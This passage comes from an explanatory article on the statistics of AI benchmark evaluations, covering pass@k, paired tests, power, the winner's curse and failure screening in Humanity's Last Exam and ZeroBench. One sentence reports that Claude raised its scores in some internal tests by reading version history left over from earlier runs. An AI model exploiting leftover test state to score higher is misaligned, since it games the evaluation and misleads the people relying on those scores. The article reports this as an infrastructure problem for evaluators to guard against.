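Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one of these factors, resource limits, on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The same Claude model attempted the same tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended limits to no limits. The pass rate was 6 points higher with no limits than under strict enforcement, and the share of tasks that failed because of infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%.

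Increasing resources to as much as three times the recommended amount reduced crashes but hardly changed the pass rate, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the pass rate rose by almost 4 points while infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6 points. The extra memory let the model succeed with methods that need more of it, such as installing large software packages. A resource limit can therefore change which skills raise a model's score. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 tasks, each run ten times.

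Time limits penalise slow models in a similar way. Terminal-Bench version 4.0 gives every task eight hours, and the strongest models now rarely run out of time, but Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes did. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard evaluation, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

Runs may also affect one another. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that leftover files or a shortage of memory can make several runs fail together. Leftover files can also raise scores, as when Claude gained an advantage in some internal tests by reading the version history from earlier runs. Tasks can also change after release, because test environments depend on outside software that changes, as Buchanan, Linderman and Re note in *Benchmarks as Software*.

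A fault or setting that affects the whole evaluation adds variance that does not shrink as k or n grows. Suppose such effects typically move the score by 2 points. With eight runs per task, the error for the exact tasks in the made-up suite rises from 1.9 points to 2.7, and more runs under the same conditions cannot bring it below 2. Anthropic has noticed informally that pass rates shift with the time of day, and suggests spreading runs over several times and days. Evaluators can also start each run from a clean environment and publish the limits they used.

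### At least one success, or success every time

Some uses call for a measure other than the average pass rate. A programmer who can reliably check solutions may need only one success in several attempts, while a company that lets an agent handle refunds needs it to succeed every time. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k runs at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed, both averaged over tasks. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer service agents, introduced pass^k for work that requires consistency.

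The obvious way to estimate pass@k is to take a task's measured pass rate p and calculate 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed that this gives answers that are too low on average, and proposed an unbiased alternative. For a task with c passes in m runs:

- pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)
- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero when b is larger than a. One formula gives the share of possible groups of k runs with at least one pass, and the other gives the share with only passes. The evaluator then averages the results over tasks.

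Suppose a model passes a task in three of six runs. Of the 15 possible pairs of runs, three contain only passes and three only failures, so the estimate is 80% for pass@2 and 20% for pass^2. The shortcut, which treats the measured 50% pass rate as the true rate, gives 75% and 25%. Those values are correct if the true rate is 50%, but six runs of such a task won't always produce three passes. Over many sets of six runs, the shortcut averages 71% and 29%, while the unbiased estimates from counting pairs average the correct 75% and 25%.

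The formulas need at least k independent runs, and *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) adds that the number of runs, m, should be reasonably large relative to k for a stable estimate. It also criticises the misuse of m to count the automated tests applied to a single solution. Passing nine of ten tests in one attempt is very different from solving the problem in nine of ten attempts.

The two measures can diverge widely on the same tasks. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview with its more elaborate scaffold had a pass rate of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If its chance of passing had been 34.4% on every task, pass@5 would have been 88% and pass^5 0.5%. The actual gap was much narrower because the agent nearly always failed some tasks and nearly always passed others.

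Anthropic's guide says that by ten runs pass@k approaches 100% while pass^k falls to 0%. That happens only if there is no task the model always passes or always fails. In the made-up suite, pass@k cannot exceed 66.7% and pass^k cannot fall below 33.3%, however large k is.

Neither measure justifies publishing the best of several complete evaluations as the pass rate. DeepSWE-preview's best score in ten evaluations was 37.0%, 2.6 points above its average. The exaggeration is larger on a small suite. Model A has a true rate of 50% on its 30 tasks, but its best score in five evaluations would average 56%, and its best in ten would average 58%. A developer who published only the best score could appear to improve a model just by testing it more often.

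Sometimes a user cares about success over more attempts than the evaluator can run. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) fit a mixture of Beta distributions to the results of a few runs and use it to predict success over many. From five runs per task, they predicted pass^60 and the average of pass@k over every k from 1 to 60. On sets of competition mathematics, the average error was about 5 to 7 points, compared with 13 to 15 for the shortcut. They recommend the unbiased formulas whenever there are at least k runs.

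Such predictions depend on the assumed shape of the distribution. A model with a 2% pass rate on a task will fail five times in a row 90% of the time, yet it has a 70% chance of solving the task at least once in 60 attempts, so five failures can hardly distinguish the task from an impossible one. On the 30 tasks of AIME 2025, the 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide because they allowed for the small number of tasks. Each interval contained its reference value, which came from 80 runs per task. This is a weak check because the reference values came from the same 30 tasks, so it did not test whether the intervals would hold for new ones.

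### Dividing a budget between tasks and runs

An evaluator who is building a suite has to choose both numbers. Let T be the cost of creating a task, R the cost of a run, B the between-task variance and W the average within-task variance. A suite of n tasks with k runs each costs n(T + Rk), so a budget of M pays for M/(T + Rk) tasks. Putting this into the variance formula gives:

variance = (B + W/k) × (T + Rk) / M

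Multiplying out the brackets gives BT + WR + BRk + WT/k. The first two terms do not depend on k. The third grows with k and the fourth shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal. Solving BRk = WT/k gives the best number of runs:

k = √((T/R) × (W/B))

In the made-up suite, W/B is 0.5. If a task costs 100 times as much as a run, the best k is √50, or about 7. The next table assumes a budget equal to the cost of 3,210 runs, enough for 30 tasks with seven runs each.

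| Runs per task | Tasks the budget allows | Error for tasks of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.8 | 8.9 |
| 4 | 30.9 | 7.8 |
| 7 | 30.0 | 7.7 |
| 14 | 28.2 | 7.8 |
| 50 | 21.4 | 8.9 |

Any number of runs from four to 14 is almost as good as the best number, so rough estimates of the costs and variances are enough. On 50 questions from FRAMES, a test of finding and combining information, Mustahsan and colleagues found intraclass correlations between 0.50 and 0.74 for eight models. With those correlations and the same cost ratio, the best number of runs is between six and ten.

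The best number of runs changes more when several models share a suite. With ten models, each task's cost is spread over ten evaluations, and the best number falls to about two runs of each task per model. If new tasks cost nothing extra, as when the evaluator is choosing from a large existing set, one run on as many tasks as possible gives the smallest error, though some tasks need a second run if the evaluator wants to measure run noise. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that if the between-task variance is five times the within-task variance, 100 tasks run four times each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks run 40 times each.

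Comparing models requires more runs of each task. When the same tasks are hard for both models, much of the between-task variance cancels, so run noise makes up a larger share of the error. Model B, for example, passes the uncertain tasks 70% of the time. If a task still costs 100 times as much as a run, the best number of runs per task for measuring B's lead is about 29 for each model, up from 7.

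## Comparing two models and working out power

Suppose an older model passes 12 of 30 tasks, as in the earlier example, and a newer one passes 18 of the same 30. The newer model leads by 20 points. If each model had attempted its own separate set of 30 tasks, the standard error of the lead would come from adding the two variances:

√(0.4 × 0.6/30 + 0.6 × 0.4/30) = 12.6 points

The 95% interval for the lead would then run from −5 to 45 points, so the older model might be slightly better. But this calculation doesn't account for the two models having attempted the same tasks.

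### Comparing results task by task

Much of the task sampling error cancels when two models attempt the same tasks, so an evaluator should subtract one model's result from the other's on each task and treat the 30 differences as the data. The *paired standard error* is the standard deviation of these differences divided by the square root of the number of tasks. Suppose the results are as follows.

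| | Older model passed | Older model failed |
|---|---|---|
| Newer model passed | 10 | 8 |
| Newer model failed | 2 | 10 |

The models agree on 20 tasks, each of which contributes a difference of zero. If only the newer model passed b tasks and only the older one passed c, the paired standard error is close to:

(1/n) × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)

With b = 8 and c = 2, this gives 9.9 points, and the interval for the lead narrows to between 1 and 39 points. When tasks come in families, the clustered formula applies to the differences instead of the scores.

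How much this helps depends on the correlation r between the two sets of results, as a formula from Miller shows:

paired variance = SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂

SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two separate scores. In the example, r is 0.39. Readers cannot work out r from two published scores, so Miller asks developers to publish r along with the paired error.

If nobody has published the paired standard error of the gap between two models' scores, readers can estimate it with a rule of thumb from Wang. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, it was usually about the same as the standard error of one model's score. For 30 tasks and a pass rate near 50%, that is about 9 points, so a lead has to reach about 18 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

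### The exact McNemar test

The paired interval still relies on the normal approximation, which is doubtful with only ten disagreements. The exact *McNemar test* doesn't use this approximation. It considers only the tasks on which the models disagree. If the models are equally good, each of these tasks is as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The *p-value* is the chance that a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one, in either direction. By convention, a result is significant at the 5% level if its p-value is below 0.05.

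For a split of 8 to 2, the p-value is 2 × (1 + 10 + 45)/1,024, or 0.11, so the lead is not significant, although the paired interval just excluded zero. But the exact test is stricter than intended. With ten disagreements, only 10–0 and 9–1 count as significant, and equal models would produce one of those splits about 2% of the time rather than 5%.

If two models disagree on m tasks, the strongest possible evidence is one model winning all of them, which gives a p-value of 2 × (1/2)ᵐ. That is 0.063 for 5–0 and 0.031 for 6–0, so a lead of fewer than six tasks cannot be significant at the 0.05 level, however large the suite, as Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) point out in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*. Each task the weaker model wins raises the number the stronger model must win.

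| Tasks only the weaker model passes | Tasks only the stronger model must pass | p-value | Lead on a suite of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.031 | 20 points |
| 1 | 8 | 0.039 | 23 points |
| 2 | 10 | 0.039 | 27 points |
| 3 | 12 | 0.035 | 30 points |

McNemar's test needs a single pass or failure per task. *DRBENCHER* (2026), a test of 268 research questions, gave each model three runs per question and took the majority result. This loses information, because a model that passes two of the three runs on a question counts the same as one that passes all three.

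A *permutation test* can use the average of several runs instead. It takes the difference between the two models' averages on each task. If the models are equally good, each difference was equally likely to have the opposite sign, so the test flips the signs at random many times and counts how often the overall gap is at least as large as the observed one.

### How often 30 tasks would reveal a real difference

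*Power* is the chance that a test detects a difference of a given size if it exists. Evaluators usually aim for 80%. Suppose two models have true pass rates of 40% and 60%, and each attempts a separate set of 30 tasks. The measured lead varies around the true 20 points with a standard error of 12.6 points. To be significant, it has to exceed 1.96 standard errors, or 25 points, which happens about 35% of the time.

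When both models are tested on the same tasks, power depends on how many tasks only the first model solves and how many only the second solves. The next table uses the normal approximation and one run per task.

| Relation between the models | Only the stronger passes | Only the weaker passes | Power with 30 tasks | Tasks for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated results, or separate tasks | 36% | 16% | 35% | 95 |
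| Partly the same strengths | 25% | 5% | 57% | 52 |
| The weaker model never wins | 20% | 0% | 78% | 32 |

With separate tasks, each model needs 95 of its own. The last column comes from the formula

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/δ²

where δ is the true lead and V is the variance of the difference on a single task. The 1.96 sets the 5% significance level and the 0.84 sets the 80% power. For the middle row, V is 0.25 + 0.05 − 0.2², or 0.26.

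These figures are optimistic for such a small suite. In the middle row, the exact McNemar test would detect the difference only about 40% of the time. Even if the weaker model never solved a task that the stronger model failed, the test's power would be 57%.

V includes run noise, so running each task several times also increases power. Models A and B in the made-up suite differ by 6.7 points. Detecting that difference with 80% power takes about 287 tasks with one run each, or about 61 tasks with six runs each.

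Srinivasan and Menzies estimated the power of real suites from public records of agents' results. They used the pattern of disagreements between agents to simulate how large a true lead must be to be detected.

| Suite | Tasks | Smallest lead that can be significant | True lead for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 33 | 18.2 points | 22.8 points |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 48 | 12.5 points | 20.7 points |
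| τ-bench, airline tasks | 50 | 12.0 points | 30.2 points |
| GAIA | 165 | 3.6 points | 13.3 points |
| USACO | 307 | 2.0 points | 6.6 points |

On AssistantBench, the best and worst of 32 agent runs were only 15.2 points apart, so no pair could differ significantly. There are slightly more airline tasks than SWE-bench Verified Mini tasks, but the airline tasks have less power because more of the disagreements cancelled out. *OpenGameEval* (2026), with 84 programming tasks in a game engine, can detect a 9.2-point difference between a typical pair of its 13 models.

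Detecting changes in rare failures requires far larger tests. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how often each of eight suites of safety prompts would detect a fall in the rate of harmful answers from 1% to 0.5%. Power ranges from 14.9% for a suite of 250 prompts to 59.3% for one of 2,100. Reaching 80% power would take about 3,700 prompts for each model. The calculation assumes the harm rates and treats prompts as independent, so it describes the effect of a suite's size, not the quality of its prompts.

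### Significant differences are too large

Low power also distorts the significant differences that a test finds. A measured lead has to be large to be significant, and when the true lead is small, only chance error can make it large enough. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, define two errors that can affect significant results. A *Type S* (sign) error puts the wrong model ahead. A *Type M* (magnitude) error exaggerates the difference, and they measure the exaggeration by dividing the average size of the significant differences by the size of the true difference.

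The next table applies their method to two models that disagree on 30% of the tasks in a suite of 30, again with the normal approximation.

| True lead | Power | Significant results with the wrong model ahead | Average size of a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 5% | 28% | 23 points |
| 5 points | 8% | 9% | 24 points |
| 10 points | 17% | 1% | 25 points |
| 20 points | 57% | under 0.1% | 26 points |

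A significant gap on this suite averages about 25 points whether the true lead is 2 points or 20, so readers can learn very little from its size about how much better the leading model is. According to Gelman and Carlin, exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below 50%, and sign errors become a problem when it is below 10%. At 80% power, the average exaggeration is only 12%.

A large sample can still mislead if the true effect is tiny. For example, a survey of 2,972 people found that 56% of the most attractive parents' first children were girls, compared with 48% for other parents. Earlier research on birth ratios suggested a true difference of no more than 1 percentage point. If it were 1 point, a statistically significant result from that survey would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and would exaggerate the difference eightfold on average.

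In *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses*, Jaksic, Perneger and Combescure (2026) object to the Type M measure because it ignores signs, so it can exceed 1 even when nobody has discarded the non-significant results. They prefer to average the significant results with their signs kept. In the first row of the table, that average would be a lead of about 10 points instead of 23, but still five times the true lead.

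The calculation requires an assumed true difference. Gelman and Carlin insist on taking it from outside the study, because the measured difference may be exaggerated. An evaluator could use the typical difference between successive versions of a model on larger tests. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a comparison of coding agents, suggests planning for the smallest difference that would change a decision. Gelman and Carlin warn that such a figure may be larger than any difference likely to exist. A test planned that way would miss only differences that don't matter much to the user, but any statistically significant difference it found could still be badly exaggerated.

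### Overlapping intervals

Readers often compare models by checking whether their error bars overlap. The older model's Wilson interval (25% to 58%) overlaps widely with the newer one's (42% to 75%). *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a paper on household health surveys, explains that a difference is significant if the two 95% intervals do not overlap, but may still be significant if they do.

Two models' scores can differ significantly even when their 95% confidence intervals overlap. Suppose the models attempt separate sets of 100 tasks and pass 42 and 58. Their intervals, 32% to 52% and 48% to 68%, overlap, but the p-value for the difference is about 0.02. Two intervals of equal width stop overlapping only when the gap between the scores exceeds 3.92 times the standard error of one score. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is 1.41 times that of one score, so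 a gap of 2.77 times the standard error of one score is enough for significance at the 5% level.

When two models attempt the same tasks, comparing their separate intervals overstates the uncertainty in the difference even more, because each interval includes shared error that cancels in a comparison. With true pass rates of 40% and 60% on 30 tasks, the observed gap must reach 35 points for the separate intervals not to overlap, 25 points for an unpaired test to detect a difference, and 18 points for a paired test if the stronger model alone passes 25% of tasks and the weaker model alone passes 5%. METR (2026) likewise notes that its error bars are somewhat smaller for comparisons between models than for individual models, because the models' results are correlated.

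### Showing that two models are about equally good

A non-significant difference does not show that two models are equal. Suppose both pass 15 of 30 tasks, and each passes five tasks that the other fails. The measured difference is zero, but its standard error is 10.5 points, so one model could easily be 10 or 15 points better than the other.

An *equivalence test* can provide evidence that any difference is small. The evaluator first chooses a margin, such as 10 points, within which a difference would not matter. The test then has to reject both the possibility that the first model is at least 10 points better and the possibility that the second is, each at the 5% level. To do this, the evaluator checks whether a 90% interval for the difference lies entirely between −10 and 10 points. The interval is 90% because each of the two tests leaves 5% at one end.

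For the tied models, this interval runs from −17 to 17 points, so the test fails. If the models still disagreed on a third of tasks in a larger suite, the suite would need 91 tasks for an exact tie to pass, and about 286 for models that really are equal to have an 80% chance of passing.

Srinivasan and Menzies checked both kinds of evidence on SWE-bench Verified Mini, where 34 agent runs make 561 pairs. After a correction for the number of comparisons, 40% of the pairs did not differ significantly, but the 90% interval for the difference lay within 10 points of zero in only 4.8% of all pairs. The most accurate run cost $170.78. A run costing $34.16 scored 14.6 points lower, a difference of seven tasks, which was not significant. A buyer who therefore assumed the two agents were equally good could save four fifths of the cost but lose a good deal of accuracy. Srinivasan and Menzies treat the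 cheaper agent as a candidate for further testing.

### Comparisons among many models

Comparing every pair among ten models takes 45 comparisons. If all ten were equally good and each comparison had a 5% chance of a false positive, there would be about two false positives on average. The chance is higher than 5% for a pair picked because it has the best and worst scores. Suppose ten equally good models attempt the same 30 tasks and each pair disagrees on 30% of them. By the normal approximation, the gap between the best and worst scores would average 22 percentage points, while a pair chosen in advance would need a gap of only about 20 points for significance.

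The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. For 45 pairs, the level drops from 5% to 0.11%. A model would then have to win 11 disagreements without losing any, a lead of 37 percentage points on 30 tasks.

*Holm's method* gives the same protection against any false positive but is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/45, the next with 0.05/44 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The *Benjamini–Hochberg method* accepts some false positives but aims to keep their average share of the significant results below a chosen level, such as 5%. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, 37% of pairs were not significant without correction, 40% with Benjamini–Hochberg and 63% with Bonferroni.

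Even very large tests may fail to separate models with neighbouring ranks. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed published scores of nine models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU. After Holm's correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours were not significant. These were gaps of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, and by the normal approximation each would have been significant without the correction. The models' answers to individual questions were not public, so Chandrahas had to use an unpaired test. A paired test might well have separated more of the neighbours.

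### Choosing the best of several systems

A developer often tests several systems on the same tasks, picks the one with the highest score and reports that score. The winner probably had good luck as well as ability, so its score is too high on average. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*.

The size of the effect depends on how much the models' true pass rates differ. Suppose the true pass rates of ten models have a standard deviation of 5 points, and their unshared errors have a standard deviation of 7. Real differences then account for about a third of the variance in the scores (25 out of 74). The top model's score will be about 13 points above the average of the ten, but its true pass rate will be only about 4 points above it. Four times as many tasks would halve the errors and raise the share of variance due to real differences to about two thirds.

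In October 2026, Hu and Tang published experiments on this effect in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. They had Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions for answering questions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, scored them on a small selection set, and kept the best one if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang measured true performance on 600 other questions.

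The first experiment compared selection sets of 8 to 256 questions. With 16 questions, the winning version's real advantage over the average of its round was between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage, depending on the model and the type of question. In a second study, with a plan fixed in advance, the model reused one selection set for many rounds. The final score on that set was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points too high with 256.

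Scores in the loop could also rise without any real improvement. When a newer Qwen model started from instructions that were already good, its scores on 16 questions rose by 12.5 points for one type of question and 14.1 for another. Its accuracy on the 600 other questions fell by 2.2 points for the first type and did not change for the second.

A stricter rule for accepting changes did not solve the problem. On one type of question, requiring a significant McNemar test rejected many good changes along with the bad ones, and two models lost 7.4 and 12.3 points of real improvement as a result. Someone choosing among several systems, who would pay the same for any of them, can reasonably take the top scorer even if its lead is not significant, but it would be a mistake to expect it to keep scoring that high.

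Fresh tasks give a fairer estimate. Hu and Tang scored the first and final instructions on 64 questions that they had not used in the selection. This removed the average bias in the reported improvement and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. Their questions were short and easy to score, but writing 64 fresh tasks as laborious as those in MCP-Atlas would take almost 300 hours.

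## What choosing tasks by earlier failures does to the scores

Designers of hard tests often write more tasks than they need, try them on existing models and keep only those that one or more models failed. This is *failure screening*, and a model whose failures they use to choose the tasks is a *filter model*. A model that has just failed a set of tasks has probably had some bad luck, so its next score on the same tasks will tend to be higher, which is the reverse of the winner's curse.

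### Why the filter model scores better the next time

Suppose a designer writes 60 candidate tasks, runs one model once on each, and discards the 30 that it passes. The model's score on the remaining 30 is 0%. But some of those are tasks that it passes at least half the time and happened to fail on that run. If it attempts the 30 again, it will pass a few without having improved. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*: when people select cases for an extreme result that was partly luck, the next measurement tends to be less extreme.

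The size of the effect depends on the model's chance of passing each candidate task. Suppose these chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the pass rate on all candidates is 50%, and the designer keeps a task only if the model fails it k times in a row.

1. A task with chance p survives the screen with probability (1 − p)ᵏ.
2. Averaged over all values of p from 0 to 1, this is 1/(k + 1), which is the share of candidates that survive.
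3. A task survives and then passes on a fresh run with probability p(1 − p)ᵏ. The average of this is 1/(k + 1) − 1/(k + 2), or 1/((k + 1)(k + 2)).
4. Dividing the result of step 3 by that of step 2 gives the expected pass rate on the surviving tasks, 1/(k + 2).

| Failures required | Candidates that survive | Filter model's pass rate on a fresh run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 33% |
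| 2 | 33% | 25% |
| 5 | 17% | 14% |
| 10 | 9% | 8% |

For a single failure, there is a formula that works for any spread of chances:

pass rate after one failure = original pass rate × (1 − intraclass correlation)

If every task is a coin toss, the intraclass correlation (the between-task share of the variance) is zero, and the tasks kept by screening are no harder than the rest because the failures were all luck. The correlation is 1 if the model always passes some tasks and always fails the others, in which case the filter model scores zero on the kept tasks in every later run. The even spread has a correlation of one third, which gives the 33% in the table. For GPT-5 on the hardest GAIA questions (a pass rate of 44.2% and a correlation of 0.63), keeping only the questions it failed in one run would have given an expected score of about 16% on the next run.

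### A rival with different strengths

If a rival is exactly as good as the filter model, its chances of passing are also spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the tasks it finds hard are also unrelated to those the filter model finds hard, selecting tasks by the filter model's failures doesn't change the rival's average score. The rival passes 50% of the surviving tasks, however many failures the designer required. It leads the filter model by 17 percentage points after one required failure and by 36 after five.

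Real models find many of the same tasks hard, which shrinks this gap. In the next table, the two models' chances of passing a task are equal for some fraction of the tasks and unrelated for the rest.

| Tasks equally hard for both | Rival's score after one failure | Rival's lead | Rival's score after five failures | Rival's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 17 points | 50% | 36 points |
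| 50% | 42% | 8 points | 32% | 18 points |
| 80% | 37% | 3 points | 21% | 7 points |
| All | 33% | 0 | 14% | 0 |

Even in the bottom row, where neither model has an unfair lead, the same two models score 50%, 33% or 14% depending on how many failures the designer required when screening tasks. A score of 14% on a screened suite therefore doesn't mean that the model can do 14% of the work in that field, and it isn't comparable with a score on a suite that was screened differently.

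In the other rows, the filter model is also at a disadvantage, and because this is a bias, a larger suite doesn't remove it. With 300 surviving tasks and one run each, the standard error of the unrelated rival's 17-point lead would be about 4 points, so the lead would nearly always be statistically significant. The rival really is better on those 300 tasks, but it would be a mistake to conclude that it is better at tasks of that kind. Screening can even reverse the true order. A filter model that passes 60% of the candidate tasks, with an intraclass correlation of one third, scores 40% on the tasks it has already failed once, which puts it behind an unrelated rival that passes 50%.

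Early gains on a new suite can also appear without any progress. In the third row of the table, the filter model scores 0% and an equally able model scores 37%. If the second model came out a year later, a chart of the two scores would look like a large advance. Of the 37 points, 33 are the filter model's regression to the mean and the other 4 are its handicap.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known screened test is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. It has 2,500 public questions in over a hundred subjects, written by nearly 1,000 specialists. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes the screen. The submission system tried each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and also on o1-mini and o1-preview if the question had no image. A question with a short exact answer passed the screen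 only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess.

The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts. About 13,000 questions stumped the models and went to expert reviewers, who cut them to 6,000 candidates. The public set came from these. Contributors could alter a question and try again, so although the 13,000 are 19% of the attempts, 19% isn't the share of questions the models failed.

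When the organisers ran the finished exam, the filter models no longer scored zero. The table gives the results on the questions without images, which all eight models could attempt.

| Model | Used in the screen | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 7.8% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% |
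| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 8.5% |
| o3-mini (high effort) | No | 13.4% |

Phan and colleagues attribute the non-zero scores to randomness in the models' answers and lucky guesses. The marker had also changed, from GPT-4o during the screen to o3-mini afterwards. Reviewers had edited many questions in between, and according to their instructions, models often get a question right once someone has tidied its mathematical formatting.

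The filter models' scores are low even for a screen with this many models. If six models all had the same chance of solving any given task, and those chances were spread evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks, each model's expected score on another attempt at the tasks all six had failed would be 1/8, or 12.5%. None of the four in the table reached 8%, which suggests that most of the questions were close to impossible for them and that bad luck explains only a small part of the original zero.

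The table doesn't show a clear handicap either. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same period, scored only 0.7 points higher than o1. The most likely sign of a handicap is o3-mini's 5.6-point lead over o1, but that lead came almost entirely from mathematics (18.6% against 7.4%) and physics (15.3% against 6.9%). In the humanities, o3-mini scored lower than o1. A handicap should have lowered o1's scores in most subjects, so the pattern looks more like a real difference in strengths. Scores on the unscreened questions would settle whether o1 was handicapped.

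*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* version of the HLE paper, gives margins of error for the full exam, such as 2.7% ± 0.6 for GPT-4o and 4.1% ± 0.8 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These margins cover only sampling error. The paper warns separately that "small inflections close to zero accuracy are not strongly indicative of progress". A rise from 3% to 6% might come from a better model, or from an equally good one that was not used to screen the questions.

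Later gains are far too large to be regression to the mean. GPT-5 scored 25.3%, and by August 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 55.5% on 2,158 questions without images, according to Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*. The models used to filter questions all scored 8% or less on the finished exam, and those scores already include their regression to the mean, so the rise above that level needs another explanation. The obvious explanation is that newer models are better, though the *Nature* paper lists models released after the exam separately because their developers could have seen the questions.

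Results from later models also reveal differences in difficulty that the filter models were too weak to detect. Nearly every HLE question entered the exam after every filter model had failed it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Humanity's Last Exam*, a question-by-question record of 19 later systems, includes sample questions that none, 44% and 78% of the systems tested on them answered correctly.

### ZeroBench

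ZeroBench, a set of 100 questions about images, took screening further, with a target score of exactly zero. The questions ask for things like the total weight of the dumbbells in a photograph. At release, all 20 models its designers tested scored 0% in a single attempt.

The same models did better with more attempts. The single attempt used a temperature of zero, at which a model mostly repeats its answers, so running it again would have shown little regression to the mean. ZeroBench's results page also reports five runs per question at a temperature of 0.7 for 19 of the 20 models. Fifteen of the 19 answered at least one question correctly. The best, Gemini 2 Flash Thinking, answered seven questions correctly at least once but none all five times. It therefore succeeded in 7 to 28 of its 500 runs, a pass rate between 1.4% and 5.6%, although its headline score was zero.

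The designers tested 26 newer models over the following year. The paper *ZeroBench*, presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, reports that the best results had reached 19% for pass@5 (at least one success in five runs) and 6% for pass^5 (success in all five). The best pass@5 result had earlier been 7%. The earlier 0% came from single attempts, so it can't be compared with the 19%.

The 6% is better evidence of progress. A model with a 50% chance of answering a question correctly would get it right five times in a row only 3% of the time, so luck can hardly explain six such questions. All these figures are the best among many models, so they are slightly too high. With six questions out of 100, the Wilson confidence interval is also wide, from 3% to 12%.

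A suite can't rank models that all score zero on it, so the designers split the 100 questions into 334 easier subquestions, such as how many dumbbells there are. At release, models scored between 3.4% and 24.3% on these subquestions, a range wide enough to separate the weakest models from the strongest.

### What screening does to rankings

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied how the filter model affects rankings. They used 18 language models of the time and four existing datasets, two that asked whether one sentence follows from another and two that asked multiple-choice questions about common sense. Each model in turn served as the filter, or "adversary". An algorithm called AFLite trained many simple classifiers on the filter model's internal representation of the questions, removed the questions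 that most of the classifiers got right, and repeated the process. The researchers then tested all 18 models on the remaining questions.

Screening made the tests harder for nearly every model, and screening with stronger models made them harder still. On MNLI, one of the sentence datasets, most models scored between 80% and 90% before screening. After screening with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

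The rankings became unreliable because they changed with the choice of filter model, most of all on the two sentence datasets. This was partly noise, because once the scores had bunched between 35% and 45%, a few questions could move a model several places. But filtering also put the filter model itself at a disadvantage. When a copy of a model had screened the questions, that model typically fell several places. No model rose, and only the weakest, already near the bottom, did not fall.

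A filter model can do worse than guessing. Phang and colleagues saw this in ANLI, a dataset whose human writers tried to fool a particular model as they wrote. RoBERTa-Large, the model the writers faced in the second and third rounds, scored markedly below chance on those rounds, while most other models scored about at chance. The screen keeps questions on which the filter model tends to give a wrong answer, whereas a random guesser has no such tendency to select against.

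The same thing happens with current models. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) started with 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's examinations for appeal-court judges and tried to remove those that a model could answer from the options alone. Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options for each question, eight times in random orders, and discarded every question that it answered correctly five or more times, which left 8,128.

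With the questions hidden, Haiku, the model used for the screen, scored 20.4% on the remaining items, below the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the screen, scored 51.5%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro later scored 49.3%. Stronger models could therefore still answer about half of the items without seeing the questions, even though Haiku's results gave no sign of this.

Ovcharov also measured how often each of 12 other models chose the same option as Haiku. Models that agreed with Haiku more often tended to lose more from the screen, as expected from the table of rivals. The correlation was 0.89, but it fell to 0.58 without one small model that answered "A" nearly every time. With 11 models, that is suggestive but not conclusive.

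### Why designers screen anyway

Automatic screening by models saves reviewers' time. HLE's reviewers needed an estimated three to five minutes per question, so reviewing each of the 57,000 attempts that failed the screen would have taken at least 2,850 hours.

Screening also restores headroom, the room for a better model to score higher. Suppose a model passes 27 of 30 tasks. A perfect successor could pass only three more, and a lead of fewer than six tasks can't be significant on McNemar's test. On 30 tasks that the older model mostly fails, the successor could lead by well over six. When HLE was released, leading models scored over 90% on MMLU and under 10% on HLE.
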